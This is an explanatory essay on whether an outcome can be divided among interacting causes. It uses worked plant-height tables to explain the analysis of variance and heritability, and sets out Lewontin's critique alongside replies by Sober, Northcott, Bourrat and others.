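# Dividing an outcome among causes that interact

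## Causes, interaction and the analysis of variance

Causal apportionment is the attempt to say how much of an outcome each of its causes is responsible for. The philosopher Northcott (2006) opens *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* by asking whether roadworks or traffic lights delayed a commuter more, and whether a plant owes its height more to its genes or its environment. The commuter can probably add up the minutes. The plant question is harder because the effects of genes and soil can depend on each other. Geneticists nevertheless have a standard statistical method, the analysis of variance, that gives a percentage for each factor, and they have argued for decades about what those percentages measure.

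### Two pairs of workers

The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated the difficulty with two examples from a building site in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, a reprint of a 1974 article). In the first, two men lay bricks to build a wall, and counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution. Suppose the first man lays 300 and the second 200. The first would have laid his 300 even if the second had stayed at home, and the wall would be 300 bricks short without him, so every way of measuring his contribution gives 300 of the 500 bricks.

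In the other case, one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Lewontin calls it absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks. The ratio would describe what the wall is made of, not how much of the work each man did. Dividing the credit in other ways also fails. If each man gets credit for whatever would be missing without him, each gets the whole wall, and the credit adds up to two walls. If each gets credit for what he could build alone, neither gets anything. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to say what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertilizer and what proportion from water, or how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

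Apportionment starts once everyone agrees that both causes were present and wants to know how much each one contributed. Finding out which of two possible causes was at work is a different problem, and Lewontin does not object to that kind of inquiry. For example, a doctor may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from two copies of one rare harmful gene variant or from many ordinary genes of small effect acting together with the environment. Only one answer is right for that patient, and evidence can, at least in principle, settle which.

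### Four plants

To illustrate the problem, the table gives invented heights, in centimetres, for plants of two genotypes (genetic make-ups) grown with and without fertilizer.

| | No fertilizer | Fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Genotype 2 | 20 | 50 |

Two causes are *additive* when the effect of changing one is the same whatever the state of the other. The two bricklayers are additive, but the plants' genes and fertilizer are not, since fertilizer adds 10 cm to genotype 1 and 30 cm to genotype 2. Similarly, replacing genotype 1 with genotype 2 has no effect without fertilizer and adds 20 cm with it. An *interaction* is a departure from additivity on a stated scale of measurement, here height in centimetres.

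An outcome can need two causes without those causes interacting. Northcott illustrates this with a made-up table of corn heights for three strains and three fertilizers. Each step up in the price of the strain adds 5 cm under every fertilizer, and each step up in the quality of the fertilizer adds 30 cm to every strain. Corn needs both a genome and somewhere to grow, yet there is no interaction within these nine combinations. Whether causes interact depends on which states are compared, and the result would be very different if "no genome" were one of them.

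The joint effect of two causes is the change in the outcome when both change together. If the baseline is genotype 1 without fertilizer, at 20 cm, and genotype 2 with fertilizer is at 50 cm, the joint effect of changing both genotype and fertilizer is 30 cm.

- The *solo effect* of a cause is the change produced by adding it while the other cause is absent or at baseline. Fertilizer has a solo effect of 10 cm. Genotype 2 has a solo effect of 0.
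- The *removal effect* of a cause is the change produced by taking it away while the other stays in place. Starting from the 50 cm plant, taking away the fertilizer costs 30 cm, and putting genotype 1 back in place of genotype 2 costs 20 cm.
- The *surplus* is the joint effect minus the sum of the solo effects, so here it is 30 − (10 + 0) = 20 cm.

If *a* and *b* are the two solo effects and *s* is the surplus, the joint effect is *a* + *b* + *s*. Taking away the first cause leaves only *b*, so its removal effect is *a* + *s*. Likewise, the second cause has a removal effect of *b* + *s*. Because both removal effects include the whole surplus, those in the table add up to 50 cm, which is 20 cm more than the joint effect. The solo effects leave out the surplus and add up to 10 cm, which is 20 cm too little. The mortar mixer and the bricklayer are an extreme case, with solo effects of zero and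 a surplus equal to the whole wall.

The surplus can be negative. Suppose two dressings supply the same missing nutrient, so that either one alone adds 10 cm and the two together add 12. The surplus is −8 cm, and removing either one from the pair reduces the gain by only 2 cm. The sign can also depend on the choice of baseline, even though the plants are the same. If genotype 2 is the baseline in the plant table, fertilizer alone adds 30 cm, changing to genotype 1 alone adds nothing, and the two changes together add only 10 cm, so the surplus is −20 cm. Genotype, unlike fertilizer, has no natural "absent" state, so someone has to choose the baseline strain. Dividing a surplus between its causes, if that is possible, requires separate rules.

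### Splitting the variance

The analysis of variance instead starts from the differences among the plants in the same table. The *variance* of a set of measurements is the average of their squared deviations from the mean. The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the term in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918), a study of human traits such as stature, and gave a reason for squaring. When two independent causes each spread a population out, their variances add up, but their standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances, do not. Standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to give 5, not 7, because the variances 9 and 16 add up to 25. So one can assign each cause a fraction of the total variance, and the fractions add up to one.

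Fisher went to work at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, in 1919, and applied the idea to crops. In *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, Fisher and Mackenzie (1923) tested the common belief that varieties of a crop differ in their response to manures. They suspected that many of the apparent differences were ordinary experimental error, so they needed to separate the effect of variety, the effect of manure, and any tendency of the varieties to respond differently. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, their paper contains the first published analysis of variance table, with entries for variety, manure and their interaction. Fisher's textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) describes the method as separating the variance attributable to one group of causes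 from the variance attributable to others. It treats interaction as the case where changing one factor does not have the same effect at every level of the other.

The four plants have the same layout as the potatoes, on a smaller scale. In a large population where all four combinations are equally common and nothing else affects height, the mean height is 30 cm. The four heights deviate from the mean by −10, −10, 0 and +20 cm. The squared deviations are 100, 100, 0 and 400, and their average, the total variance, is 150 cm².

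*Analysis of variance* (ANOVA) splits each deviation into parts. In the form Lewontin gives it, the equation is

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

where Y is one plant's height, m is the population mean, G is the average height of all plants with the same genotype, and E is the average height of all plants in the same environment. GE is the interaction, meaning whatever part of the average deviation for that combination is left over after the first two terms. The last term, e, takes in individual accidents and measurement error, and is zero here by assumption.

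Genotype 1 averages 25 cm and genotype 2 averages 35, against an overall mean of 30, so their parts are −5 and +5. Plants without fertilizer average 20 cm and plants with it average 40, so the parts for fertilizer are −10 and +10. The interaction column gives what is left of each group's deviation from the overall mean after subtracting its genotype and fertilizer parts.

| Plant | Height | Deviation from mean | Genotype part | Fertilizer part | Interaction part |
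|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1, no fertilizer | 20 | −10 | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Genotype 2, no fertilizer | 20 | −10 | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| Genotype 1, fertilizer | 30 | 0 | −5 | +10 | −5 |
| Genotype 2, fertilizer | 50 | +20 | +5 | +10 | +5 |
| Average of squares | | 150 | 25 | 100 | 25 |

Genes account for 25 of the total variance of 150 (17%), fertilizer for 100 (67%), and the interaction for 25 (17%). The percentages add to 101 because of rounding. The interaction parts are all 5 cm in size, a quarter of the 20 cm surplus. Squaring removes their signs, so the variance split is the same whichever strain is the baseline.

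The three variances add up to the total because the four combinations are equally common, which makes a plant's genotype independent of whether it had fertilizer. In real populations, genotype and environment are often correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry gives the example of plants whose genotype tends to make them large and also leads them to end up in richer soil, through root growth or seed dispersal. The total variance then includes a further term for the covariance between genes and environment, which belongs to neither factor alone.

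Interaction can be small or absent. Northcott's corn table has none by design, with fertilizer accounting for about 97% of the variation and strain for 3%. A potato experiment in Fisher's textbook also showed little interaction. It grew twelve varieties on three patches each, and each patch had one row with a basal dressing, one with added sulphate of potash and one with added chloride of potash. Variety accounts for about 61% of the total sum of squared deviations across the 108 yields, and the choice of dressing for about half of one percent. The varieties showed no sign of responding differently to the dressings. Fisher thought potash had so little effect because the plants on the basal dressing evidently already had all they needed.

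### Heritability

*Heritability* is the proportion of a trait's variance in a population that is assigned to genetic variance. For the four plants it is 25/150, or 17%. Modern estimates for human height are about 80% within a single population, according to *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018).

The definition of heritability does not settle how to count the interaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the interaction between genes and environment separately from the genetic variance, which gives the 17%. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, a 2024 article in the journal PNAS, describes a broad version of heritability that counts the interaction as genetic, which would make the figure for the same plants 50/150, or 33%. Animal and plant breeders mostly use a narrower ratio. It includes only the genetic variance that comes from gene variants whose effects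 add up, because that part predicts how far selective breeding will shift the next generation.

Researchers can't fill in a table like the plant table for people, because they would have to raise copies of the same person in different environments. They compare relatives instead. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds share a home. Researchers assume that the correlation between identical twins is the genetic share plus the shared-home share, and that the correlation between fraternal twins is half the genetic share plus the same shared-home share. Doubling the difference between the two correlations then gives the genetic share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of height, where correlations of 0.95 and 0.55 yield a genetic share of 2 × 0.40, or 80%. The calculation has no term for interaction between genes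 and environment, so it assumes the interaction is negligible.

Xu (2026) points out in *Heritability* that the standard definition of heritability refers to the population that supplied the data, whereas estimates from families and pedigrees, even with good data, describe a hypothetical founding population of unrelated individuals. The genetic variance in a sample of ten pairs of identical twins is about 5% smaller than in the founding population, and the gap can be much wider in small samples of closely related individuals.

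### One plant and a population of plants

We can ask two similar questions about the plant table. The first is how much of the 50 cm reached by this fertilized plant of genotype 2 came from the fertilizer, and how much from its genes. The second is how much of the variation in height across the whole population goes with differences in fertilizer, and how much with differences in genotype. The 17%, 67% and 17% are answers to the second question only.

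Fisher warned about this on the first page of the 1918 paper. He wanted writers to stop speaking loosely of a "percentage of causation", because such wording hides the difference between one person and a whole population. On Lewontin's account, scientists saw no way to tell how much of a person's height was due to genes, so they turned to the population and asked how much of a person's deviation from the average height went with a deviation in genes. He argues that this is not an analysis of causes unless the causes are additive. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, one of two common errors in interpreting heritability is still to treat the sources of variation in a trait as causes of the trait.

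The second row of the ANOVA table shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Without fertilizer, a genotype 2 plant is exactly as tall as a genotype 1 plant, but its genotype part is +5 cm and the other's is −5 cm. The +5 cm reflects genotype 2's average height across all plots, including those with fertilizer, and the value in the interaction column cancels it. Northcott makes the general point that ANOVA uses every cell of the table, while the height of a plant in one cell does not causally depend on the heights in the others.

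If a field is sown entirely with genotype 2 and fertilized throughout, every plant is 50 cm tall, so there is no variance for ANOVA to divide. But each plant is still 30 cm taller than it would have been without fertilizer, so one can ask how much of its height the fertilizer supplied.

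## Lewontin's argument that analysing variance is not analysing causes

Lewontin wrote his 1974 paper during a dispute about race and intelligence. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued that IQ has a heritability of about 80%, and that the average gap in scores between black and white Americans was therefore too large for environmental differences to explain. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) describes Lewontin's first reply, from 1970, that the heritability of a trait within a population is no evidence about why two populations differ. He imagined two genetically different populations, each so inbred that its members are genetically identical. All the variation within each population is environmental, so the heritability is zero, yet the difference between the two averages can be entirely genetic. Conversely, all the variation within each population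 can be genetic while the difference between them is entirely environmental.

In 1974 Lewontin made a more general objection in response to two articles by the geneticist Newton Morton and colleagues, who warned readers not to treat heritability as a guide to how well a medical or environmental intervention would work. Lewontin agreed, but he blamed the mistake on ANOVA itself, which Morton's group went on using. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was probably telling a wider audience what population geneticists already accepted. The biologist Lancelot Hogben had made similar points in 1933, and the astrophysicist David Layzer published a formal version in 1974.

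The paper contains two arguments, one about a single plant or person and the other about what happens when geneticists study a population.

### No shares for a single event

The argument about single events has two premises.

1. If several causes interact to produce an event, no definite amount of the event belongs to each cause.
2. Genes and environment interact to produce an organism's traits.
3. So no definite amount of an organism's trait belongs to its genes, and none to its environment.

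Lewontin supports premise 1 with the example of the men who mix the mortar and lay the bricks. For premise 2, he argues that every organism's traits result from the biochemical activity of its genes in a unique sequence of environments, and from the developmental events that follow. He thinks geneticists still forget this when they use the word "phenocopy" for an abnormality that looks like the effect of a mutant gene but supposedly comes from the environment. In his view, genes and environment produce both the mutant and the phenocopy, and any difference between them is that the mutant involves one gene of large effect and the phenocopy many genes of small effect.

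He says that the conclusion follows if the causes interact "in any generally accepted meaning of the word", which is too broad. His remarks about development show only that an organism needs both genes and an environment. Northcott's corn also needs both, but has no interaction between them. If "interact" means only that both causes are needed, premise 2 is obviously true, but the building site does not support premise 1, because the mixer and the bricklayer also have a large surplus. If it means that the effects depart from additivity, the building site does support premise 1, but premise 2 becomes an empirical claim that researchers have to check for each trait on a stated scale.

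Critics dispute both premises. The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that additivity determines whether a single event can be divided among its causes. Northcott measures the strength of each cause against a stated contrast, which is possible even when causes interact, and rules such as the Shapley value divide the surplus itself. Geneticists disagree about how large interactions are.

### A different question about a population

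The argument about populations is the better known of the two.

1. ANOVA divides an organism's deviation from the population mean. It does not divide the trait itself.
2. It works from averages: the average for each genotype over the environments present, and the average for each environment over the genotypes present.
3. Unless genes and environment are additive, the gaps between these averages change with the mix of genotypes and environments, even if every combination still produces the same trait as before.
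4. An analysis of causes has to describe how the trait depends on genotype and environment, and this does not change with the mix.
5. So, unless genes and environment are additive, ANOVA is not an analysis of causes.

Lewontin calls such a result "local". It is *population-bound*, meaning that it holds only for the present mix of causes in one population.

For example, suppose the farmer in the previous section fertilizes 90% of the plants of each genotype instead of half. The four heights stay the same, but genotype 1 now averages 29 cm and genotype 2 averages 47 cm, because more of each genotype's plants are fertilized. The variance assigned to genes rises from 25 to 81 cm². The variance assigned to fertilizer falls from 100 to 36 cm², because few plants now go without it, and the variance assigned to the interaction falls from 25 to 9 cm². The table repeats the calculation for other fields,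 always with equal numbers of the two genotypes.

| Plants given fertilizer | Total variance (cm²) | Genes | Fertilizer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| 50% | 150 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 90% | 126 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 100% | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The heritability of height ranges from 2% to 100% depending on the share of plants the farmer fertilizes, though no plant's response to fertilizer changes. The variance assigned to fertilizer also changes with the mix of genotypes. With half the plants fertilized, it is 36 cm² if one plant in ten is genotype 2, and 196 cm² if nine in ten are. Because the genetic variance depends on the mix of environments and the environmental variance on the mix of genotypes, Lewontin concludes that "the appearance of the separation of causes is a pure illusion".

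ANOVA measures everything in units of the trait, here centimetres of height, and not in units of nitrogen or temperature. So a small environmental variance may mean that the environment hardly varies, or that it varies a great deal but the organisms present are insensitive to it. A small genetic variance may mean that genes hardly affect the trait, or that everyone in the population carries the same version of genes that affect it strongly. Lewontin objects that human geneticists usually want to know which of these is true, and they cannot find out from ANOVA. He also calls the equation a tautology, because it holds for any set of data.

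### Holding one cause fixed

When causes interact, the variation left after one cause stops varying can depend on the value at which that cause is fixed, so its variance share can't be read as the amount of variation that would disappear. Lewontin quotes Jensen as explaining the environmental variance in this way, as what would remain without any genetic variation. The half-fertilized field has a total variance of 150 cm². If the farmer sows only genotype 2 and still fertilizes half the field, the plants are 20 or 50 cm tall and the variance rises to 225 cm². If the farmer sows only genotype 1, they are 20 or 30 cm tall and the variance falls to 25 cm².

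The two changes are +75 and −125, an average reduction of 25, which equals the genetic variance. So the genetic variance is the average reduction over the two ways of making the field uniform, weighted by how common each genotype was, and neither way reduces the variance by that amount. Lewontin draws the same lesson from his own example, in which the curves cross. Nobody can predict whether the variance will rise or fall without knowing how each genotype responds to each environment, how common each one is, and which of them will remain.

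*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* reaches a compatible conclusion using models that specify what each variable depends on. In the standard model, heritability reflects how much the variance would change if genetic differences disappeared, but when genes and environment interact or are correlated, ANOVA gives the wrong figure.

One might hope to avoid the problem by building causation into the definition of heritability. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability: A Counterfactual Perspective*, compare an individual with an imaginary non-identical twin, whose genotype is an independent draw from the same population and who lives in exactly the same environment. Their heritability is the variance of the difference between the two, divided by twice the variance of the trait:

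ξ = Var(Y(G) − Y(G′)) / 2Var(Y)

Here Y(G) is the individual's trait and Y(G′) is the twin's. In the half-fertilized field, half the twin pairs have different genotypes, and those pairs differ by 20 cm if they get fertilizer and not at all otherwise. So a quarter of all pairs differ by 20 cm, the variance of the difference is 100, and the heritability is 100/300, or 33%. This figure includes both the genetic variance and the interaction. In the field where 90% of plants get fertilizer, the same formula gives 71%.

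The new definition is causal, but the value it gives still depends on the population. Lei and colleagues consider this desirable, since heritability is a concept about populations. They also show that data can generally only put bounds on the value, because nobody can observe the same individual with two genotypes.

### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wants geneticists to study the *norm of reaction*, the table or curve showing the trait a genotype produces in each environment. Each row of the plant table in the previous section is a norm of reaction with only two environments. In a series of diagrams, he plots the trait against an environmental variable such as temperature, with one line for each of two genotypes.

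In one diagram, the lines for two genotypes both rise with temperature, but one is steeper, so they cross. Over the full range, the genotypes have the same average, and the interaction between genotype and temperature is strong. But in a population that lives mostly at the cold end, where the flatter line is higher, ANOVA would show strong effects of genotype and temperature and very little interaction.

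Another diagram has two overlapping humps, a shape Lewontin says is common for enzyme activity. Each genotype does best at a different temperature. Neither is better overall, and neither rises or falls steadily with temperature. If the population lives at temperatures well above or well below where the humps cross, ANOVA again attributes large shares of the variance to genotype and temperature and almost none to interaction.

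A third diagram shows what biologists call canalization. The lines are flat and close together over the range of conditions the species has usually lived in, and they spread apart outside that range. Genes and environment both seem unimportant under normal conditions, but both matter in a new environment. A variance estimate from the normal range would not show this.

Lewontin also redraws real data that the geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky published in 1944. They measured how well larvae of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Each line in the graph represents a strain with two identical copies of one chromosome, taken from a wild population. A few strains survive poorly at every temperature, probably because each carries a single harmful gene of large effect. In most of the others, survival changes with temperature by different amounts,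 and many of the lines cross. Shen and Feldman describe later experiments in which Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta found that temperature also affected the number of bristles on the flies differently in different strains.

Researchers can breed many fruit flies with the same genotype and raise them in any conditions they like. Lewontin admits that this is impossible for people, so researchers cannot get norms of reaction for complex human traits. Defenders of heritability have used this against him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that his criticism survives, because a norm of reaction is more informative wherever researchers can get one. I would add that heritability estimates do not become more informative when a norm of reaction is unavailable.

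Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a different objection to the diagrams, which all show a single, smoothly varying environmental factor on the horizontal axis. ANOVA starts from differences between locations or families, and each difference may come from many factors, which need not be the same for every genotype. Taylor worries that the diagrams make it look easy to trace those differences to a measurable cause such as temperature. Finding the factor is a large part of the problem in human studies.

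### Additivity and the reasons for assuming it

Lewontin makes one exception, for norms of reaction that are parallel lines. Genes and environment then have additive effects, so ANOVA can estimate how the trait depends on its causes, and he says the present mix of genotypes and environments becomes irrelevant.

When causes are additive, their effects stay the same from one population to another, but their percentages of the variance can change. Suppose genotype 2 always adds 20 cm to a plant's height, fertilizer always adds 10 cm, and half the plants in each field have genotype 2. If half the plants are fertilized, genes account for 80% of the variance and fertilizer for 20%. If 90% are fertilized, the figures are 92% and 8%. An ANOVA that reports effects in centimetres would therefore carry over from one field to the other, but a heritability estimate would not.

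He thinks researchers usually have one of four reasons for assuming additivity, and he rejects all of them.

The first is that, without evidence either way, an additive model is the simplest, and the separate effects of causes will usually matter more than their interactions. Lewontin calls this prejudice. Systems that are just starting to change often show large separate effects, but these disappear as the systems approach equilibrium, and the interactions dominate. Additive genetic variance follows this pattern under natural selection. He concedes that it is unclear how the point applies to genes and environment.

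Another reason for assuming additivity is that it is a good first approximation, like the first terms of a Taylor series. A Taylor series replaces a complicated function with a sum of simpler terms, and the first few are often accurate enough close to a chosen starting point. Suppose a crop's yield equals its units of water multiplied by its units of nitrogen. With 10 units of each, the yield is 100, and one more unit of either adds 10. An additive approximation therefore predicts 120 for 11 units of each, when the true yield is 121. For no water and 20 units of nitrogen it predicts 100, when the true yield is zero. Lewontin replies that the approximation is only good near the starting point, which for ANOVA is the population mean. Defending additivity this way therefore means accepting that the result depends on the population.

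Researchers may also run an ANOVA, find little interaction and conclude that it was reasonable to assume additivity. Lewontin objects that a population living in a narrow range of environments will usually show much less interaction than exists over the whole range. In the plant example, interaction is 7% of the variance when 90% of the plants get fertilizer and 1% when 99% do, although the surplus is 20 cm in both fields.

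Finally, he accuses some researchers of assuming additivity because it suits the conclusion they want. His example is Jensen's diagram of IQ against the richness of the environment, in which the lines for different genotypes spread apart as the environment improves and never cross. If the diagram is right, some genotypes do better than others in every environment, and better schools would widen the gaps. Lewontin says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for the diagram.

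### A heritability of 1.0

It is also a mistake to think that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. Lewontin points out that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 in a population today and a completely different heritability after a simple change in the environment. Otherwise doctors could not treat inborn errors of metabolism, as they now do.

The usual example is phenylketonuria. People with this disorder have mutations in the PAH gene that leave them unable to process phenylalanine, a component of protein in ordinary food. Without treatment the disorder causes severe intellectual disability, but a diet low in phenylalanine prevents most of the harm. The fully fertilized field is similar. Heritability there is 100%, and genotype 2 is 20 cm taller than genotype 1, but without fertilizer both would be 20 cm tall. In both cases, an environmental change removes most or all of a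 difference that was entirely genetic in the population where it was measured.

### When genes and environments go together

A correlation between genes and environments causes a separate difficulty from interaction, and it arises even when their effects are additive. Suppose that in the earlier additive example, where genotype 2 adds 20 cm and fertilizer adds 10, every genotype 2 plant gets fertilizer and no genotype 1 plant does. The plants are then 20 or 50 cm tall, and the variance in height is 225 cm². Genes alone would produce a variance of 100 and fertilizer alone 25. The remaining 100 comes from the covariance between the two.

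Lewontin mentions two ways this can happen. Organisms may choose their environments, as when a genotype that tolerates heat badly seeks out cooler places, or others may treat them differently because of their genes. For the second, he traces a chain from amino acid metabolism to melanin in the skin, skin colour, discrimination in hiring and lower income. In a population where this happens, ANOVA would simply show that "economic success" is heritable.

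Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, try to say which of these correlations should count as genetic, starting from a standard division into three types. In passive correlation, children get both their genes and their home environment from their parents, and it is widely agreed that any variation due to the home counts as environmental. In reactive correlation, others respond to a person's genetic traits. Their example, from the sociologist Christopher Jencks and colleagues, is a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school, so that genes for red hair lower reading scores. In active correlation, people choose their environments partly because of their genes, like children who love the smell of old books and so read more.

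Most writers count the reactive cases as environmental and disagree about the active ones. Lynch and Bourrat object that the causal structure is the same in both. A genetic difference produces a difference in the environment, which then changes the trait. They propose counting the correlation as genetic whenever it starts in the individual's own genotype, which gives

H² = (V_G + 2Cov(G, E₁)) / V_T

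where V_G is the genetic variance, V_T is the total variance and E₁ is the part of the environment that the genotype brings about. If genotype 2 plants reach richer soil because of the way their roots grow, this gives a heritability of 200/225, or 89%. If the farmer happened to plant them there for unrelated reasons, it is 100/225, or 44%. Oddly, in the first case the formula leaves the 25 that comes from soil alone with the environment, although the genotype also caused the difference in soil. By their own reasoning it seems that this should count as genetic too.

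Under the proposal, if people bully red-haired children and the bullying lowers their IQ scores, the bullying raises the heritability of IQ. Lynch and Bourrat accept this. They think it sounds wrong because people confuse genetic causes with blame and with what nobody can change. They cite experiments by the psychologist Mark Alicke, whose subjects read about a speeding driver who has an accident. The subjects named the driver as the cause less often when another person had also contributed than when a tree branch had. They assigned that other person more of the causal responsibility when the driver was rushing home to hide a present than when the driver was rushing to hide cocaine.

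Lynch and Bourrat also argue that we cannot exclude a gene-environment correlation from heritability just because someone could intervene on the environment. People with phenylketonuria get a special diet because of their genes, which is a reactive correlation, yet we still treat the disease as genetic. This is a good argument for consistency. But a heritability that includes discrimination is even less useful to someone deciding what to do about low incomes, because the same number could come from a metabolic disorder or from employers' prejudice. Lewontin had already complained that ANOVA gives the same result for very different causal arrangements, and their proposal doesn't help with that. They do agree with him that any causal reading of heritability applies only to the population studied.

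### What is left for the analysis of variance

Lewontin accepts two uses of ANOVA in human genetics. It can help predict how fast selection will change a population's genetic make-up, and it can sometimes help reconstruct past selection. Both uses require splitting the genetic variance further, into additive and non-additive parts. He thinks neither is urgent, since human culture changes much faster than human genes. He sees no use for the simple split between genes and environment, and he ends by suggesting that geneticists stop looking for better ways to estimate useless quantities.

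The sociologist Jeremy Freese thinks Lewontin's argument goes too far. In *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* (2006), he accepts that heritability estimates depend on the population, and complains that researchers still forget it. But he thinks an estimate is meaningful if readers apply it only to the population it describes. He adds that many findings of high heritability, taken together, helped to overcome social scientists' reluctance to consider genetic influences on behaviour at all.

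Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, makes a more ambitious reply by challenging premise 4, the claim that an analysis of causes must hold whatever the mix. Bourrat imagines four genotypes, one of which raises the risk of skin cancer. The heritability of skin cancer is zero in a population without that genotype and positive in a population with it. Each figure correctly indicates whether genetic differences cause differences in cancer in that population. A relationship that holds only for a narrow range of values of the cause or background conditions is still causal, though it explains less.

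Bourrat also argues that Lewontin's standard rules out too much, because if a causal claim had to hold in every population, much of psychology would contain no causal claims. In a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, fewer than 40% of the results may have held up, and one possible reason is that the original effects depended on background conditions that the later experiments did not reproduce.

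I think this is right about premise 4 as Lewontin seems to intend it, and it rescues the claim that heritability can be evidence of genetic causes. It gives less support to the percentages. A good drug trial's result also applies only to its population, but we can use the average effect to predict what would happen, on average, if everyone in that population took the drug. The farmer can't use the 17% for genes in the half-fertilized field to predict what would happen there if all the plants had the same genotype, because the variance would rise by half or fall by five-sixths depending on which genotype the farmer chose.

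## Contribution and difference made

Lewontin thought that interaction prevents anyone from giving each cause its share of a single outcome. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1994), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, a reprint of a 1988 article, thinks the difficulty has a different source. He considers a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity, and asks which is more responsible. Physicists can answer by calculating the gravitational force from Newton's law and the electrical force from Coulomb's law, then dividing each by the particle's mass to get an acceleration. Suppose that both forces point the same way, and that gravity accounts for 6 metres per second squared and electricity for 4. The particle accelerates at 10 metres per second squared, and gravity is responsible for 60% of that.

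Gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 6, and removing gravity would reduce the acceleration from 10 to 4, also a change of 6. So gravity's *contribution*, the amount of acceleration it supplied, equals the *difference* it made, the amount the acceleration would have changed without it. Sober argues that for a person's height, contribution and difference are separate questions, and that only the one about difference has an answer.

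### The composition of causes

Sober connects the particle with a principle that John Stuart Mill stated in the nineteenth century in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*. Causes compose when their joint effect is the sum of the effects they would have had separately, so that the surplus is zero. Mill's example is a body that one force pushes north and another pushes east. In a given time, it moves as far in each direction as the force in that direction would have carried it alone. Causes can compose even when they work against each other. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, but Mill says each has still had its full effect.

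Chemistry is Mill's main exception to the rule that the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects. Water has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen, so nobody could predict its properties by adding up theirs. But Mill points out that a compound weighs exactly as much as its elements. The same causes can therefore have definite shares of one effect and no shares of another. Oxygen supplies about 89% of water's weight and hydrogen about 11%, but neither supplies any percentage of its wetness.

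### Jane's height

Sober's other case is Jane, whose height depends on her genes and her environment. The test that worked for the particle does not work here because Jane's genes and environment, like the mortar mixer and the bricklayer, each produce nothing alone. Both solo effects are therefore zero, and both removal effects equal her whole height. The same would be true of anyone else, whatever their genes and diet. Sober concludes that the question of how much each cause contributed to Jane's height has no answer.

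The question of how much difference Jane's genes or childhood made to her height does have an answer. With other genes, or another childhood, she might have been taller or shorter, but we have to specify which other genes or childhood we mean. A population study in effect compares Jane with the people around her, so its answer depends on the population studied.

A question is *intrinsic* if facts about the single case are enough to settle it. Sober calls such a question "local", but Lewontin uses "local" to mean population-bound, which is nearly the opposite. Sober answers the two questions as follows.

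| | The particle's acceleration | Jane's height |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each cause contribute? | There is an answer, and it is intrinsic | There is no answer |
| How much difference did each cause make? | There is an answer, and it is intrinsic | There is an answer, but it is not intrinsic |

### Jane in two populations

A nine-cell table of invented heights, in centimetres, shows how the answer about Jane can change while she stays the same. Jane has genotype 2 and grew up in environment 2.

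| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| Genotype 2 | 150 | 160 (Jane) | 160 |
| Genotype 3 | 160 | 170 | 170 |

Suppose that Jane's neighbours all have genotype 1 or 2 and grew up in environment 1 or 2, with the four combinations equally common. Everyone from environment 1 is 150 cm tall and everyone from environment 2 is 160 cm tall, whichever genotype they have. Jane's genes make no difference in this population, and the heritability of height is zero.

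Now suppose her neighbours have genotype 2 or 3 and grew up in environment 2 or 3. Everyone with genotype 2 is 160 cm tall and everyone with genotype 3 is 170 cm tall, in either environment. Jane's environment makes no difference here, and the heritability is 100%.

Jane has the same genes, childhood and height in both cases, and her bones grew the same way. If heritability measured what her genes contributed, they would have contributed nothing in one case and everything in the other, only because other people moved in or out.

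One might reply that the population in this example only determines which alternatives are compared. Jane would have been 10 cm shorter in environment 1 whichever population she lived in, because that difference depends only on how her genotype responds to the two environments. The difference therefore seems to be about Jane after all, and Northcott relies on this point to apportion single cases. But it does not bring back the contribution question, because a 10 cm difference does not mean that environment 2 supplied 10 of her 160 cm and her genes the other 150.

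People often try to answer questions about one case with facts about many others. In *Reading Interrogations #7. Causal Primacy*, a set of comments on students' questions, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) discusses a night-time collision between a speeding car and a bicycle without lights. A student suggested that if 20% of accidents involve unlit bicycles and 40% involve fast cars, the cyclist should bear a third of the liability and the driver two thirds. Wright answered that it is probably impossible to say which mattered more in that one accident. One could not learn much from the percentages about accidents in general either, without also knowing how often people ride without lights and get home safely.

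### Height particles

Sober thinks we could divide Jane's height between her genes and her environment if organisms grew by collecting height particles from both. If Jane had collected 100 particles from her genes and 60 from her environment, and each made her a centimetre taller, her genes would have contributed 100 cm and her environment 60 cm. We could find this out without looking at her neighbours.

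Sober draws a general condition from examples like this. It makes sense to ask how much each cause contributed only if the causes are commensurable in the way they produce their effect. They must produce it through a shared quantity, as gravity and electricity do through force. Being measurable in the same unit is not enough. Lewontin's mortar and bricks can both be weighed in kilograms, but comparing the weights would still be absurd.

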